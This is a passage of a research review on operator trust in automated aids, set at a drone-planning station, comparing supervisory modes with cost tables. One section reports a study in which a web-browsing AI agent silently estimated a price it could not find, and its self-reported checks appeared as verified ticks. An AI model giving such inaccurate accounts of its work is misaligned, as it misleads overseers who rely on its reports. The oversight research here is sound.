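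Yet participants rated their trust in the aid at 5.26 out of 7. Half of them also saw a sentence explaining why the aid had highlighted a ship. This group trusted the aid more than the others did (5.49, compared with 5.03), but they were not measurably more accurate or more likely to follow it. A manager who saw only the trust ratings would have had little reason to suspect that people were underusing the aid.

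People may resist advice in general, not just advice from machines. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues had participants do an X-ray screening task with advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants underused both kinds of advice.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

Lee and Moray found in 1994 that people used automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and worked manually when the reverse was true. If so, an operator can underuse an aid even if she judges its accuracy correctly. Suppose she knows the aid is right 90 per cent of the time but thinks she is right 95 per cent of the time, when she is actually right only 70 per cent. She will overrule the aid whenever they disagree, and lowering her confidence in her own accuracy would help more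 than raising her trust in the aid.

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) tested this idea in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* with 80 students, who sorted products into good and faulty by the length of bars on a screen. The students first worked alone. Half then used an aid that was better than they were, and half used a worse one. Half of each group learned after every decision whether they had been right. The accuracy figures in the table are converted from sensitivity (d′), assuming people were equally inclined to give either answer.

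| | Sensitivity (d′) | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 1.79 | 81% |
| Better aid alone | 2.60 | 90% |
| Students with better aid, no feedback | 2.00 | 84% |
| Students with better aid and feedback | 2.48 | 89% |
| Worse aid alone | 1.05 | 70% |
| Students with worse aid | 1.60 | 79% |

Without feedback, students with the better aid did not do significantly better than students had done alone. Lee and Moray's account fits the ratings for the better aid, but not how students used the worse one. Students rated their confidence in their own decisions at 3.48 out of 5 and their trust in the better aid at 3.35, although the aid was clearly more accurate than they were. They rated their trust in the worse aid at only 2.53, so by that account they should have ignored it, but they followed it often enough to do worse than they had done alone.

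Students who were more confident in their own decisions did not rely on the aids any less. Trust correlated modestly with reliance (.31), but that figure seems to cover all 80 students. Those with the better aid trusted it and relied on it more, so the difference between the aids could have produced much of the correlation.

Feedback made students follow the better aid more often but did not measurably change how much they trusted it. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that students saw the task as teamwork and felt they ought to contribute, whether or not their contribution helped. They did not test this explanation, but it would account for why students underused a good aid and overused a bad one. It could also apply to approval mode, where an operator may feel she isn't doing her job if she approves everything.

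Operators may also have to choose between the automation and another person. Pearson and colleagues (2016) describe the collision of a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane in 2002. Automated systems on the two aircraft told one pilot to descend and the other to climb. The first pilot descended, but an air traffic controller told the second to descend too, and he followed the controller's instruction. He may have had no particular doubts about the automation but trusted the controller more, which a questionnaire about the automation alone would not detect.

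### Visible errors and unnoticed successes

An operator has no reason to think about an automated aid when a drone photographs its site and comes home, but a drone that flies into a missile battery leads to an investigation. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain. The students initially considered their automated aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they had an explanation of why the aid might err.

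Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how much trust falls after each error. Their 75 participants first studied a series of pictures. In each of 40 trials, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, saw an aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

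| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

One failure lowered trust by about as much as three successes raised it. The group whose aid was right 90 per cent of the time had nine successes per failure and ended with an average trust of 82. The group whose aid was right 70 per cent of the time had only 2.3 and ended at 57.

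Operators who lose more trust after a failure than they gain after a success are not necessarily making a mistake. Suppose an operator estimates an aid's reliability exactly from its record, and it has been right in nine of ten cases. One more success raises her estimate from 90 to 91 per cent, but a failure lowers it to 82, a change about nine times as large. By that standard, the participants with the most reliable aid may even have reacted mildly to its failures. The comparison is only approximate, because trust is not the same as an estimate of reliability.

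When the participant was right at first and the aid was wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if the final answer was wrong but by only 3.7 if it was right. This difference is harder to justify. Yang and colleagues call it outcome bias, because people judged equally bad advice more harshly when the result was bad. But the final answer was wrong only when participants had abandoned a right answer to follow the aid. They may have resented being misled, or been less sure of their first answer in those trials.

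The supervisory mode could affect how much trust an operator loses after each error. She may lose little trust in the aid if she catches a bad route before takeoff, but more if she hears that the drone has crashed. If exception mode lets more bad routes through, and she learns what happened to them, she may trust the same aid less than she would in approval mode.

Participants' trust in the aid also rose more when the aid was right and their own first answer was wrong than when both were right. Operators may therefore be slow to trust an aid that mostly tells them what they already know, however reliable it is.

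### Underestimating reliability

People often underestimate how reliable an aid is, as Patton's thesis noted. This may be because they treat their own answers as correct. If an operator is right 80 per cent of the time, an aid is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 74 per cent of decisions with two possible answers. An operator who never learns the correct answers and counts every disagreement as the aid's mistake will conclude that the aid is right only 74 per cent of the time. But the aid will be right in about 69 per cent of those disagreements.

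The timing of errors also affects trust. In the dissertation *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, people drove a simulated farm vehicle with an imperfect collision-avoidance system. The more recent the system's errors were, the less reliable people thought it was and the less they trusted it. An operator surveyed the day after a crash may therefore rate the aid as less reliable than she would have a week earlier, even if its record has hardly changed.

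Giving more weight to recent errors makes sense if the aid is getting worse, but it can make operators underrate an aid that has just been fixed. *Human Behavioral Response to Fluctuating Automation Reliability* (Hutchinson, Farrell and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments that could help distinguish these cases. People classified ships with automation whose reliability switched between high and low, or fell and then recovered. A station could do something similar by asking operators to estimate the aid's reliability before a fault, during it and after the repair. If their estimates stay low long after the aid has recovered, they are probably still judging it by its performance during the fault.

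### False alarms and misses

The kind of error an aid makes affects which of its outputs people ignore. Chancey and colleagues found that false alarms affect whether people comply with alarms, while misses affect whether they rely on the aid when it gives no alarm. *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006) had already examined this difference in two experiments with a simulated drone. But false alarms may be easier to notice than misses, so it was unclear whether people were responding to the type of error or to how obvious it was.

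In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) made false alarms and misses equally noticeable. Their 68 participants monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid that was prone to one or the other. Trust fell by a similar amount with both kinds of unreliable aid, but people complied more with the aid that was prone to misses and relied more on the one that was prone to false alarms.

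Two stations could therefore get the same trust scores even though operators at one ignore real collision warnings, while operators at the other obey the warnings but keep looking away from other work to check for collisions the aid might have missed. Making the alarm less sensitive might help the first station but would make the second station's problem worse.

Designers of safety systems usually prefer false alarms to misses. Wiczorek and Meyer explain that designers therefore set the alarm threshold very low. Suppose a collision aid monitors 1,000 encounters between drones, 20 of which are dangerous. It warns about all 20, but also about 60 harmless ones, so three in four warnings are false. An operator who ignores half of the warnings at random will miss about ten real dangers.

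The operator is right to doubt each warning, since it is probably false. But if she cannot check it, she should still change course whenever a collision would do more than three times as much harm as an unnecessary turn. Telling her to trust the alarm more would give her a false belief about it. The station could instead display a message explaining that most warnings are false, but that a turn uses little fuel and a collision destroys two drones.

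### Asking people to correct the automation

Asking people to correct a system can lower their opinion of it. In Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan's *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), 153 people reviewed 90 pictures, 18 of them with errors, in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. Some participants only said whether each picture was right or wrong. Others also removed wrong boxes and drew missing ones. The researchers told these participants that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds, although all the boxes had been prepared in advance.

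The people who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate. This was true whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same, although every participant saw the same total number of errors. The effects were modest, and making corrections accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the time and effort spent correcting errors make them easier to remember than the successes.

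They describe these participants as "in the loop". The participants believed their corrections would improve later outputs, but no action was waiting for their response, so this was not approval mode. A drone operator would have both roles if she redrew a bad route before approving it and the aid then learned from her version. The experiment gives some reason to expect that redrawing routes would lower her trust, but it provides little evidence about the effect of pressing "approve". It also did not test whether lower trust made anyone's decisions worse.

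The same researchers returned to the question in July 2026 with *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026). In the first of three experiments, they separated making corrections from believing that the system was learning. They combined some of the 2020 data with results from new participants, 107 people in total. Believing that the system was learning made no measurable difference. People who drew and removed boxes were more likely to think that the system had got worse, although its accuracy stayed at 80 per cent.

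However, making corrections did not significantly affect trust in this experiment, and its effect on perceived accuracy was borderline (p = .050). The paper's abstract describes a clearer drop in both than these tests support. The 2020 experiment is still the best evidence for a loss of trust, and the new result leaves the size of that loss uncertain.

The other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that contributed most to each decision. Some participants only reviewed the results, some corrected the subject and rated the words, and some also chose their own five words. Which of these tasks participants did had no measurable effect on trust or perceived accuracy. All groups thought the system became more accurate, though its accuracy again stayed at 80 per cent.

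Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference comes from how subjective the corrections are. A box either contains a face or does not, so drawing one means fixing an obvious mistake. People can reasonably disagree about which five words are most important, so choosing them may feel more like teaching the system one's own way of thinking. At the drone station, moving a route away from a missile battery would resemble drawing the box, and deciding which site to photograph first would resemble choosing the words.

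This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not vary subjectivity within one task. The text system also gave reasons for its decisions and the face system did not, which could have protected people's trust in the text system. A better test would use one system and one kind of explanation, and change only whether the corrections have a single right answer.

### One faulty drone among several

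Distrust may also spread from one machine to others. Psychologists call this the pull-down effect, and earlier evidence for it came from laboratory tasks. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Lyons and colleagues with 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. In each of six scenarios, a pilot watched four drones for errors and chose one to strike a ground target. One drone was unreliable in four of the scenarios.

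The unreliable drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the others, but it increased the pilots' workload. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities made no significant difference either. Experienced operators may therefore be able to judge each drone separately.

With only 13 pilots, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. In a simple comparison of each pilot's trust with and without a faulty drone, the difference would have to be about 0.85 standard deviations to have an 80 per cent chance of reaching statistical significance. Lyons stresses that the sample was small and that other researchers need to repeat the study. The study also cannot show that expertise protected the pilots, because it included no beginners for comparison.

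When one drone fails, it is sometimes reasonable for the operator to trust the others less. If the drone crossed a missile battery because the planning aid used an outdated map, the same aid may send the others over the battery too. It would be a mistake to keep trusting them, even though their own records were perfect. But if the drone failed because its camera was damaged, the failure is almost no evidence about the other three. After a failure, the station should show the operator which parts the drones share.

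### Justified caution and costly distrust

The number of times an operator overrules an aid is not enough to show whether the operator is too distrustful. Suppose two operators each review 1,000 assignments from an aid that is 90 per cent reliable, and each overrules 100 of them. Overruling corrects an assignment that was wrong but introduces an error if it was right, so each operator's accuracy depends on which 100 they overrule.

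| | Operator G | Operator H |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong assignments corrected | 60 | 20 |
| Right assignments spoiled | 40 | 80 |
| Joint accuracy | 92% | 84% |

G's caution raises accuracy above the aid's 90 per cent, while H's brings it below. H spoils four correct assignments for each error she corrects, but her review still reduces total harm if a missed error does more than four times as much harm as a spoiled assignment. Her low accuracy therefore does not by itself show that her distrust is harmful.

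An operator's reasons for overruling the aid also matter. An operator who rejects a route because this morning's photographs show a new enemy battery has evidence that the aid lacks. One who rejects every route over hills because a drone once crashed on a hill may be reacting to a fault that engineers fixed long ago. The station can check by comparing how often she rejected hill routes before and after the repair. If she still rejects them just as often, and most of the rejected routes are sound, she is still guarding against a fault that no longer exists.

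Operators have reason for some caution about new automation even if it has made no mistakes. An aid that was right in all of its first 20 cases could still plausibly be wrong about one time in six. The same caution would be harder to defend after 2,000 cases with only a few errors, if the new cases resemble the old ones.

When overruling does more harm than good, the station can ask the operator to estimate how often the aid is right and how often she would be right without it, then compare both estimates with the records. If she rates the aid too low, showing her its true reliability may help. If she rates herself too high, she needs feedback on her own decisions. If both estimates are accurate and she still overrules good assignments, she may believe that a reviewer who changes nothing isn't doing her job, and her supervisor should tell her when approving everything is right.

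## Interventions that change trust, accuracy or both

An intervention can improve joint accuracy by helping operators catch more of the planning aid's errors or overrule fewer of its correct assignments. The displays that researchers have tested mostly reduce mistaken overruling, so they are most helpful to operators who trust the aid too little, even when designers add them to prevent too much trust.

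### Showing how the aid reached its advice

Researchers call automation transparent if operators can see the reasoning behind its advice. At the drone station, a transparent aid might list every missile battery and storm it considered and how much each changed a route's score. An operator with this morning's photographs could then see that the list was missing a battery.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. An aid compared the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them, then recommended one. Everyone saw the aid's final scores. Half also saw which hazards it had included, such as thunderstorms, and how much it had added or subtracted for each. A storm that the aid failed to include still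 appeared on the map but not in this fuller display. The aid was 65 per cent reliable for some participants and 90 per cent reliable for the others.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave 131 students a similar task with an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. Each student completed 100 missions with a simple display that showed only how important each factor was, and 100 with a fuller display.

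| Effect of the fuller display | Gegoff and colleagues | Tatasciore and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | Rose from 88% to 94% | Rose from 86% to 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | No measurable change | No measurable change (72% and 73%) |
| Time for a correct decision | Fell from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds | Fell from 11.7 to 10.7 seconds |
| Trust, out of 5 | No measurable change | Rose from 2.41 to 2.60 |

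In both experiments, the fuller display helped people use good advice and saved time, but it did not help them catch bad advice. In the 2024 experiment, joint accuracy calculated from these rates was about 82.5 per cent with the simple display and 86.5 per cent with the fuller one, and nearly all of the gain came from accepting more right recommendations. The students had scored about 83 per cent in 20 practice missions without the aid, so the aid with the simple display seems not to have improved accuracy, even though the students had more experience by then.

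The two columns in the first row of the table do not measure quite the same thing. Gegoff and colleagues counted a success only if the participant accepted the right vehicle and correctly judged whether the aid's information was accurate. Sometimes the aid miscalculated a hazard but still recommended the right vehicle, and a participant who accepted it without noticing the mistake was not counted as successful. The fuller display made such mistakes easier to see. Some of the rise from 88 to 94 per cent may therefore come from participants understanding the aid better, rather than from a change in how often they overruled it.

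The fuller display was most useful with the less reliable aid. People with the simpler display had fewer successes when the aid was 65 per cent reliable than when it was 90 per cent, but the fuller display removed this difference. People with the fuller display caught only 65 per cent of the more reliable aid's errors, compared with 76 per cent of the less reliable aid's. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people looked less closely at the details when the aid was usually right. They did not track where people looked, so participants may instead have read the details without understanding them.

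The two experiments also disagree about trust. In 2024, each student used both displays and could compare them, and the simple display showed less than the one in 2023. Either difference could explain why trust rose only in the later experiment. (Tatasciore and colleagues describe the 2023 result as a rise in trust, but Gegoff and colleagues reported no effect.)

Earlier research also leaves it unclear whether transparency helps people catch automation's errors. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens in which transparency greatly improved accuracy but also made people depend more on automation. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people with more transparent automation rejected less of its wrong advice and were worse at telling right advice from wrong. When Patton, Wickens and colleagues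 added a sentence explaining why their aid had highlighted a ship, it raised trust but had no other effect.

### Showing the aid's confidence

A confidence label shows the operator how likely the aid is to be right but gives her no way to find the error. She could still use it to decide which cases to check.

Half of the students in the 2024 experiment saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. The researchers told them that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent confidence respectively, and the aid was right exactly that often. Yet the students who saw the labels were no more accurate, no faster and no more trusting than those who did not.

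The table shows that they did use the labels. The last row combines the other figures, given that each mission had two options.

| | "Highly confident" | "Somewhat confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 90% | 60% |
| Right advice rejected | 9% | 13% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 64% | 74% |
| Joint accuracy | 88% | 82% |

When the label showed less confidence, students rejected more incorrect recommendations but also more correct ones. When it showed high confidence, they would have done slightly better to accept every recommendation, but this would have raised their accuracy over all missions by only about one percentage point. Even near-perfect use of this label would therefore have been hard to detect in the results.

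*Transparent systems, opaque results* reports a similar failure with percentages. In its second experiment, 56 students steered a simulated ship clear of another with advice from an aid, and half saw a confidence percentage beside each recommendation. The percentages did not measurably change how often students followed the advice, how far apart the ships passed or how much students trusted the aid. But they greatly understated how much the aid's reliability varied.

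| Problem | Confidence shown | Aid right | Advice followed, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Difficult | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

The aid's reliability differed by 41 points between easy and difficult problems, but its confidence figures differed by only about ten. A student who believed the figures would have doubted the advice on easy problems, which was always right, and accepted too much of the advice on difficult ones. The experiment therefore tested poorly calibrated confidence figures, and accurate ones might have worked better.

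Also contrary to the researchers' expectations, the students followed the aid less when a problem was hard. The researchers had expected them to depend on it more, as people did in the shape-sorting experiments by Zhang and colleagues. The students received a score after every problem, and the researchers think they learned from these scores that the aid did worse on hard ones. Whether an operator should rely on an aid in a difficult case depends on whether her accuracy or the aid's falls further.

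The experiment's safety measure adds to the uncertainty. The researchers measured safety by the distance between ships, but they defined right advice by distance, efficiency and the rules of navigation combined. Ships passed about 57 pixels apart when students followed wrong advice and about 21 when they rejected it. Unless the figures are mislabelled, students could improve their safety score by following wrong advice, so the score is not a valid measure of whether a display helps people reject it.

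The first experiment in the same paper seems more encouraging. Its 72 students learned in advance that the aid took the rules of navigation into account. When the aid correctly advised a left turn, which goes against the usual rule, they followed the advice 61 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent in an earlier study. But the earlier aid used an algorithm that ignored the rules, so the improvement may have come from the new algorithm rather than the explanation. The paper also contradicts itself on safety, reporting an improvement in one discussion and none in another.

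Confidence information has worked better when low confidence meant that the advice was probably wrong. In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots received advice about ice on their aircraft. Those who saw the aid's current confidence followed wrong advice less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, the aid's low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time. Some pilots rejected all of it, which was a good rule on average but meant that they also rejected correct advice.

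A drone station should therefore check the aid's confidence scores against its past accuracy before displaying them. The scores are most useful if they identify cases where the operator is more accurate than the aid. They will do little to help with errors to which the aid assigns high confidence, such as those caused by the outdated map.

### Reviewing an agent's work

An AI agent's reasoning is harder to display because a single task can involve many steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with 12 people each. They used Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising a web-browsing agent. The interface records the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots.

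In the first study, people ran several tasks at once and reviewed the existing record. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent could not find a child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Participants found the record long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

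The second study compared three kinds of summary of finished tasks. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a short text with links to the evidence. The third, called a specification, listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. People recognised wrong answers 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the specification. However, the specification took almost nine minutes per task, while the others took about six and a half each. Each kind of summary covered different tasks, so the differences in accuracy may have little to do with the designs.

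People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's steps looked reasonable. A reasonable plan can still produce a wrong answer if the agent gets one step wrong, such as by reading the price for the wrong day. A flowchart shows the plan clearly but may hide that mistake.

For the third study, the researchers built a new version of the record around the specification. The new record marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each reviewed four answers with the old record and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the first two rows below are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

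| | Old record | New record |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when participants detected an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Confidence when participants accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

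The new record did not help people find more errors. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from two right answers, which is too few to mean much. People found errors about 40 seconds faster, but this could be chance. The clearest change was that people who missed an error were more confident that the answer was right. That result is only just statistically significant and comes from 11 answers with each record. The ratings measure participants' confidence in their own judgement, not their trust in the agent.

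Green ticks may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers prepared the new record by hand from the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported meeting still got a green tick. The tick looked like the result of a check but only repeated the agent's report. In the vehicle experiments, by contrast, participants could compare the aid's reasoning with a correct map. A drone station that puts a tick beside "route avoids all batteries" should base it on something other than the planning aid's map.

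The new record might save more time in ordinary use than it did in the study. Participants had a browser and about five minutes per answer, so many redid the task themselves. Several told the researchers they would not make that effort in daily life. A display that makes quick checks easier could matter more there, but false confidence could also do more harm, because people would be less likely to discover a mistake some other way.

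### Telling operators how reliable the aid is

Telling an operator the aid's overall reliability addresses the simplest mismatch, a wrong idea of how often the aid is right. This takes almost no time, but it does not show her which assignments are wrong, so it improves calibration without improving resolution.

Suppose an aid assigns tasks correctly 90 per cent of the time, and an operator overrules 10 per cent of its correct assignments and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. Joint accuracy is 87 per cent. She then learns the aid's true record and becomes less willing to overrule it, but no better at recognising its errors. In signal detection terms, her response criterion shifts while her sensitivity stays the same. If she now overrules only 3 per cent of correct assignments, she will overrule about 37 per cent of wrong ones. Joint accuracy rises to 91 per cent, but she accepts about 6 wrong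 assignments in every 100, up from 4. The gain in accuracy is worth the extra errors if each one wastes a flight, but not if each one loses a drone.

If an operator has trusted the aid too much, learning its record should lower her trust, so that she catches more errors but also rejects more good assignments. In Bowden and colleagues' experiment, trust and reliance followed what people believed about an aid's reliability, which suggests that disclosure can change both. It is less clear how much disclosure improves decisions. Gegoff and colleagues told some participants that their aid was "highly reliable" and others that theirs was "only reasonably reliable", but the aids also differed in actual reliability, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the description from that of experience with the aid.

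Telling people exactly how accurate an aid is may not make them rely on it enough. Bartlett and McCarley told people that their aid was right 93 per cent of the time, but most would still have done better by copying it. Feedback after every decision worked better in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, raising accuracy with the better aid but not trust. A station cannot give such feedback immediately if staff learn about errors only when drones return, but operators could practise on old assignments with known outcomes.

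### Training with failures

Telling operators that an aid can fail has less effect than letting them see it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students to supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system and warned them all that the aid might fail. During training, the aid then missed two of ten faults for half of the students, but detected and diagnosed all ten correctly for the rest.

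In the 100-minute main session, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80 per cent failed to notice the missed fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18 per cent of those who had seen missed faults in training. The groups had only about 11 people each, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

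When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, only about one in five people in each group overlooked it. The second group had apparently learned from a single real failure what the first had learned in training. Training is still preferable, because the first real failure could destroy the spacecraft.

The training also added work. Before the aid's first failure, students who had seen missed faults looked up information about 19 times a minute when no alarm was active, about a third more often than the others, who did so 14 times a minute. A drone operator on a busy shift would have to take that time from other tasks.

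The benefit was also limited to the kind of failure the students had seen. Training with missed faults did not make them check the aid's diagnoses more carefully. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74 per cent of the students followed it, with almost the same proportion in each group. In a 2006 study by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, by contrast, students who saw wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. A drone operator should therefore practise with bad routes, missed storms and any other kind of failure she is likely to meet.

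Parasuraman and Manzey write in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, in which they include both following wrong advice and missing problems that the automation has not reported. The experiment by Bahner and colleagues suggests that training can greatly reduce mistakes of the second kind, at least for a short time, though it did not eliminate them. The experiment had no later session to test whether the effect would last for months.

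Failures in training may also make operators trust a good aid too little. In the second of two experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that an aid's failures affected people more strongly than its reliable operation did. In the training above, the aid missed one fault in five. If a drone station used that failure rate to train operators on an aid that is 99 per cent reliable, they could finish the course expecting 20 times as many errors as the aid actually makes. The instructor should tell operators that the course contains extra failures and give them the aid's actual record.

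### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing functions are meant to make people think about a case for themselves. One version requires an operator to choose a drone before seeing the aid's choice, so she cannot simply accept it. Others make her wait for the advice or ask for it.

In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that prompts of this kind made people less likely to follow wrong advice from an AI system than explanations alone did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most. A station that chose its displays based on operators' preferences might therefore reject the most effective one. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, people were happier with an arrangement that made their predictions slightly worse.

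Most of the benefit can disappear if the operator then has to confirm or change the aid's answer, as it did in Agudo and colleagues' first experiment. A second person may therefore need to settle disagreements.

Deciding first takes more time than any of the displays. If planning a route takes a minute and checking one takes 20 seconds, doing both for every assignment would take four times as long as checking alone. Doing both for a random tenth of assignments would add an average of six seconds per assignment, but would protect only that tenth. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest combining prompts like these with their new record to test whether this reduces the false confidence it creates.

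### Matching the remedy to the cause

The table pairs the causes of mismatched trust with the remedies that have the best evidence, though the evidence is much stronger for some rows than for others. None of these experiments tested remedies chosen to suit the diagnosed cause of each person's mistakes.

| Likely cause | Remedy with the best evidence | Effect on accuracy | Can trust rise without accuracy? |
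|---|---|---|---|
| She expects the aid to be right more often than it is | Training that includes each kind of failure she may meet | Fewer missed faults of the kind she saw in training, with about a third more checking | Unlikely, because failures lower trust |
| Her attention is on other work | Fewer competing tasks, or a short return to manual work | Better detection of failures after manual work | Unclear |
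| Checking seems to cost too much | A display of the aid's reasoning beside independent evidence | Faster decisions and more right advice accepted, but no more errors caught | Yes, for catching errors: in one experiment trust rose and the detection rate did not |
| She cannot tell right from wrong | A judgement before she sees the advice, with disagreements sent to someone else | A better first judgement when the advice is wrong, but the second step is untested | Unlikely, because people tend to dislike such prompts |
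| She expects the aid to be right less often than it is, or overrates herself | Feedback after each decision, along with the aid's record | About five points higher with a good aid | No sign of it: accuracy rose and trust did not |
| She feels that she must contribute | Clear instructions on when to approve everything | Untested | Unclear |
| She has too much to read | A summary linked to the evidence | Possibly faster, but no more errors caught | Yes: confidence rose most when people missed an error |

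## Testing a supervisory mode before and during use

A drone station has to measure how accurate its operators are with its own planning aid, because results from students judging dots or choosing vehicles may not hold for those operators. It has to keep measuring because both the aid and the operators change.

### A test procedure

The steps below suit any supervisory mode. If a test compares several modes, each operator should try all of them, in an order that varies between operators. Otherwise practice will favour whichever mode comes last.

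1. Write down the mode's settings: what happens if the operator does not respond, how long she has, what she sees, whether she decides before seeing the aid's answer, and how many cases she gets per hour. A later change to any of these creates a new mode, which needs its own test.
2. Agree how much worse a passed error is than a false rejection, what a minute of the operator's time is worth, and the lowest acceptable detection rate. Do this before anyone sees the results.
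3. Recruit the people who will do the job, including the less experienced ones. Once they know the task, record how accurate they are without the aid and how accurate the aid is without them.
4. Run the mode at a realistic workload, including the busiest hour of a normal week and the operators' other duties. Plant faults among the aid's ordinary assignments.
5. Score accuracy and trust separately. Planted faults give the detection rate, and assignments known to be right give the false rejection rate. For trust, ask the operators at least how often they think the aid is right.
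6. Choose the mode with the lowest expected cost. If the results are too close to separate two modes, run more cases.
7. Repeat the measurements in service with occasional planted faults and a random audit of decisions that went through. Run the whole test again when the software, the routing rule or the workload changes.

Planted faults make the aid appear less reliable than it is. The station should therefore estimate the aid's reliability from its record in ordinary use, then combine that figure with the two measured rates to calculate joint accuracy. Operator trust is not a basis for choosing the mode, but it can help explain a disappointing result.

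### Three modes compared

Suppose the aid is right in 950 of 1,000 assignments. In approval mode, operators catch 40 per cent of its errors and overrule 2 per cent of its correct assignments. In exception mode, they have time to check fewer assignments, so they catch 20 per cent of the errors and overrule 0.5 per cent of the correct ones.

In routing mode, a rule refers 200 assignments to operators, including 35 of the 50 errors. Operators can spend longer on each assignment, and they catch 60 per cent of those errors. They also overrule 5 per cent of the correct assignments they receive, perhaps because they expect referred cases to be wrong.

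| Result for 1,000 assignments | No review | Approval | Exception | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that pass | 50 | 30 | 40 | 29 |
| Correct assignments overruled | 0 | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Total wrong decisions | 50 | 49 | 45 | 37 |
| Joint accuracy | 95.0% | 95.1% | 95.5% | 96.3% |
| Cost if a passed error counts ten times as much | 500 | 319 | 405 | 298 |

Exception mode makes fewer wrong decisions than approval mode but lets ten more of the aid's errors through. If a passed error is ten times as bad as a false rejection, approval mode is clearly better. The two modes are equally good when a passed error is about 1.4 times as bad, so a station that set this ratio after seeing the results could justify either one.

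Approval mode is barely more accurate than the aid alone, and it takes more than five and a half hours at 20 seconds per check. Routing takes less than two and a half hours, even at 40 seconds per check.

Routing has the lowest cost in the table, but only if the rule refers 70 per cent of the errors. The next table varies only the number of errors the rule refers, keeping the number of referred assignments at 200 and the operators' performance the same.

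| Errors among the 200 referred | Errors that pass | Correct assignments overruled | Cost at ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26 | 8 | 268 |
| 35 | 29 | 8 | 298 |
| 30 | 32 | 9 | 329 |
| 25 | 35 | 9 | 359 |
| 10 (no better than chance) | 44 | 10 | 450 |

Approval mode costs 319, so routing no longer costs less if the rule refers 31 errors or fewer. A station that tested the rule on only 50 errors and saw it refer 35 could not rule this out, because the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 81 per cent, or 28 to 40 errors in every 50.

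If the rule referred 400 assignments containing 42 errors and the operators performed as before, the cost would fall to 266. It would rise to 308 if the extra work lowered their detection rate to 50 per cent. The station therefore has to test operators at the referral rate it intends to use.

### How many faults to plant

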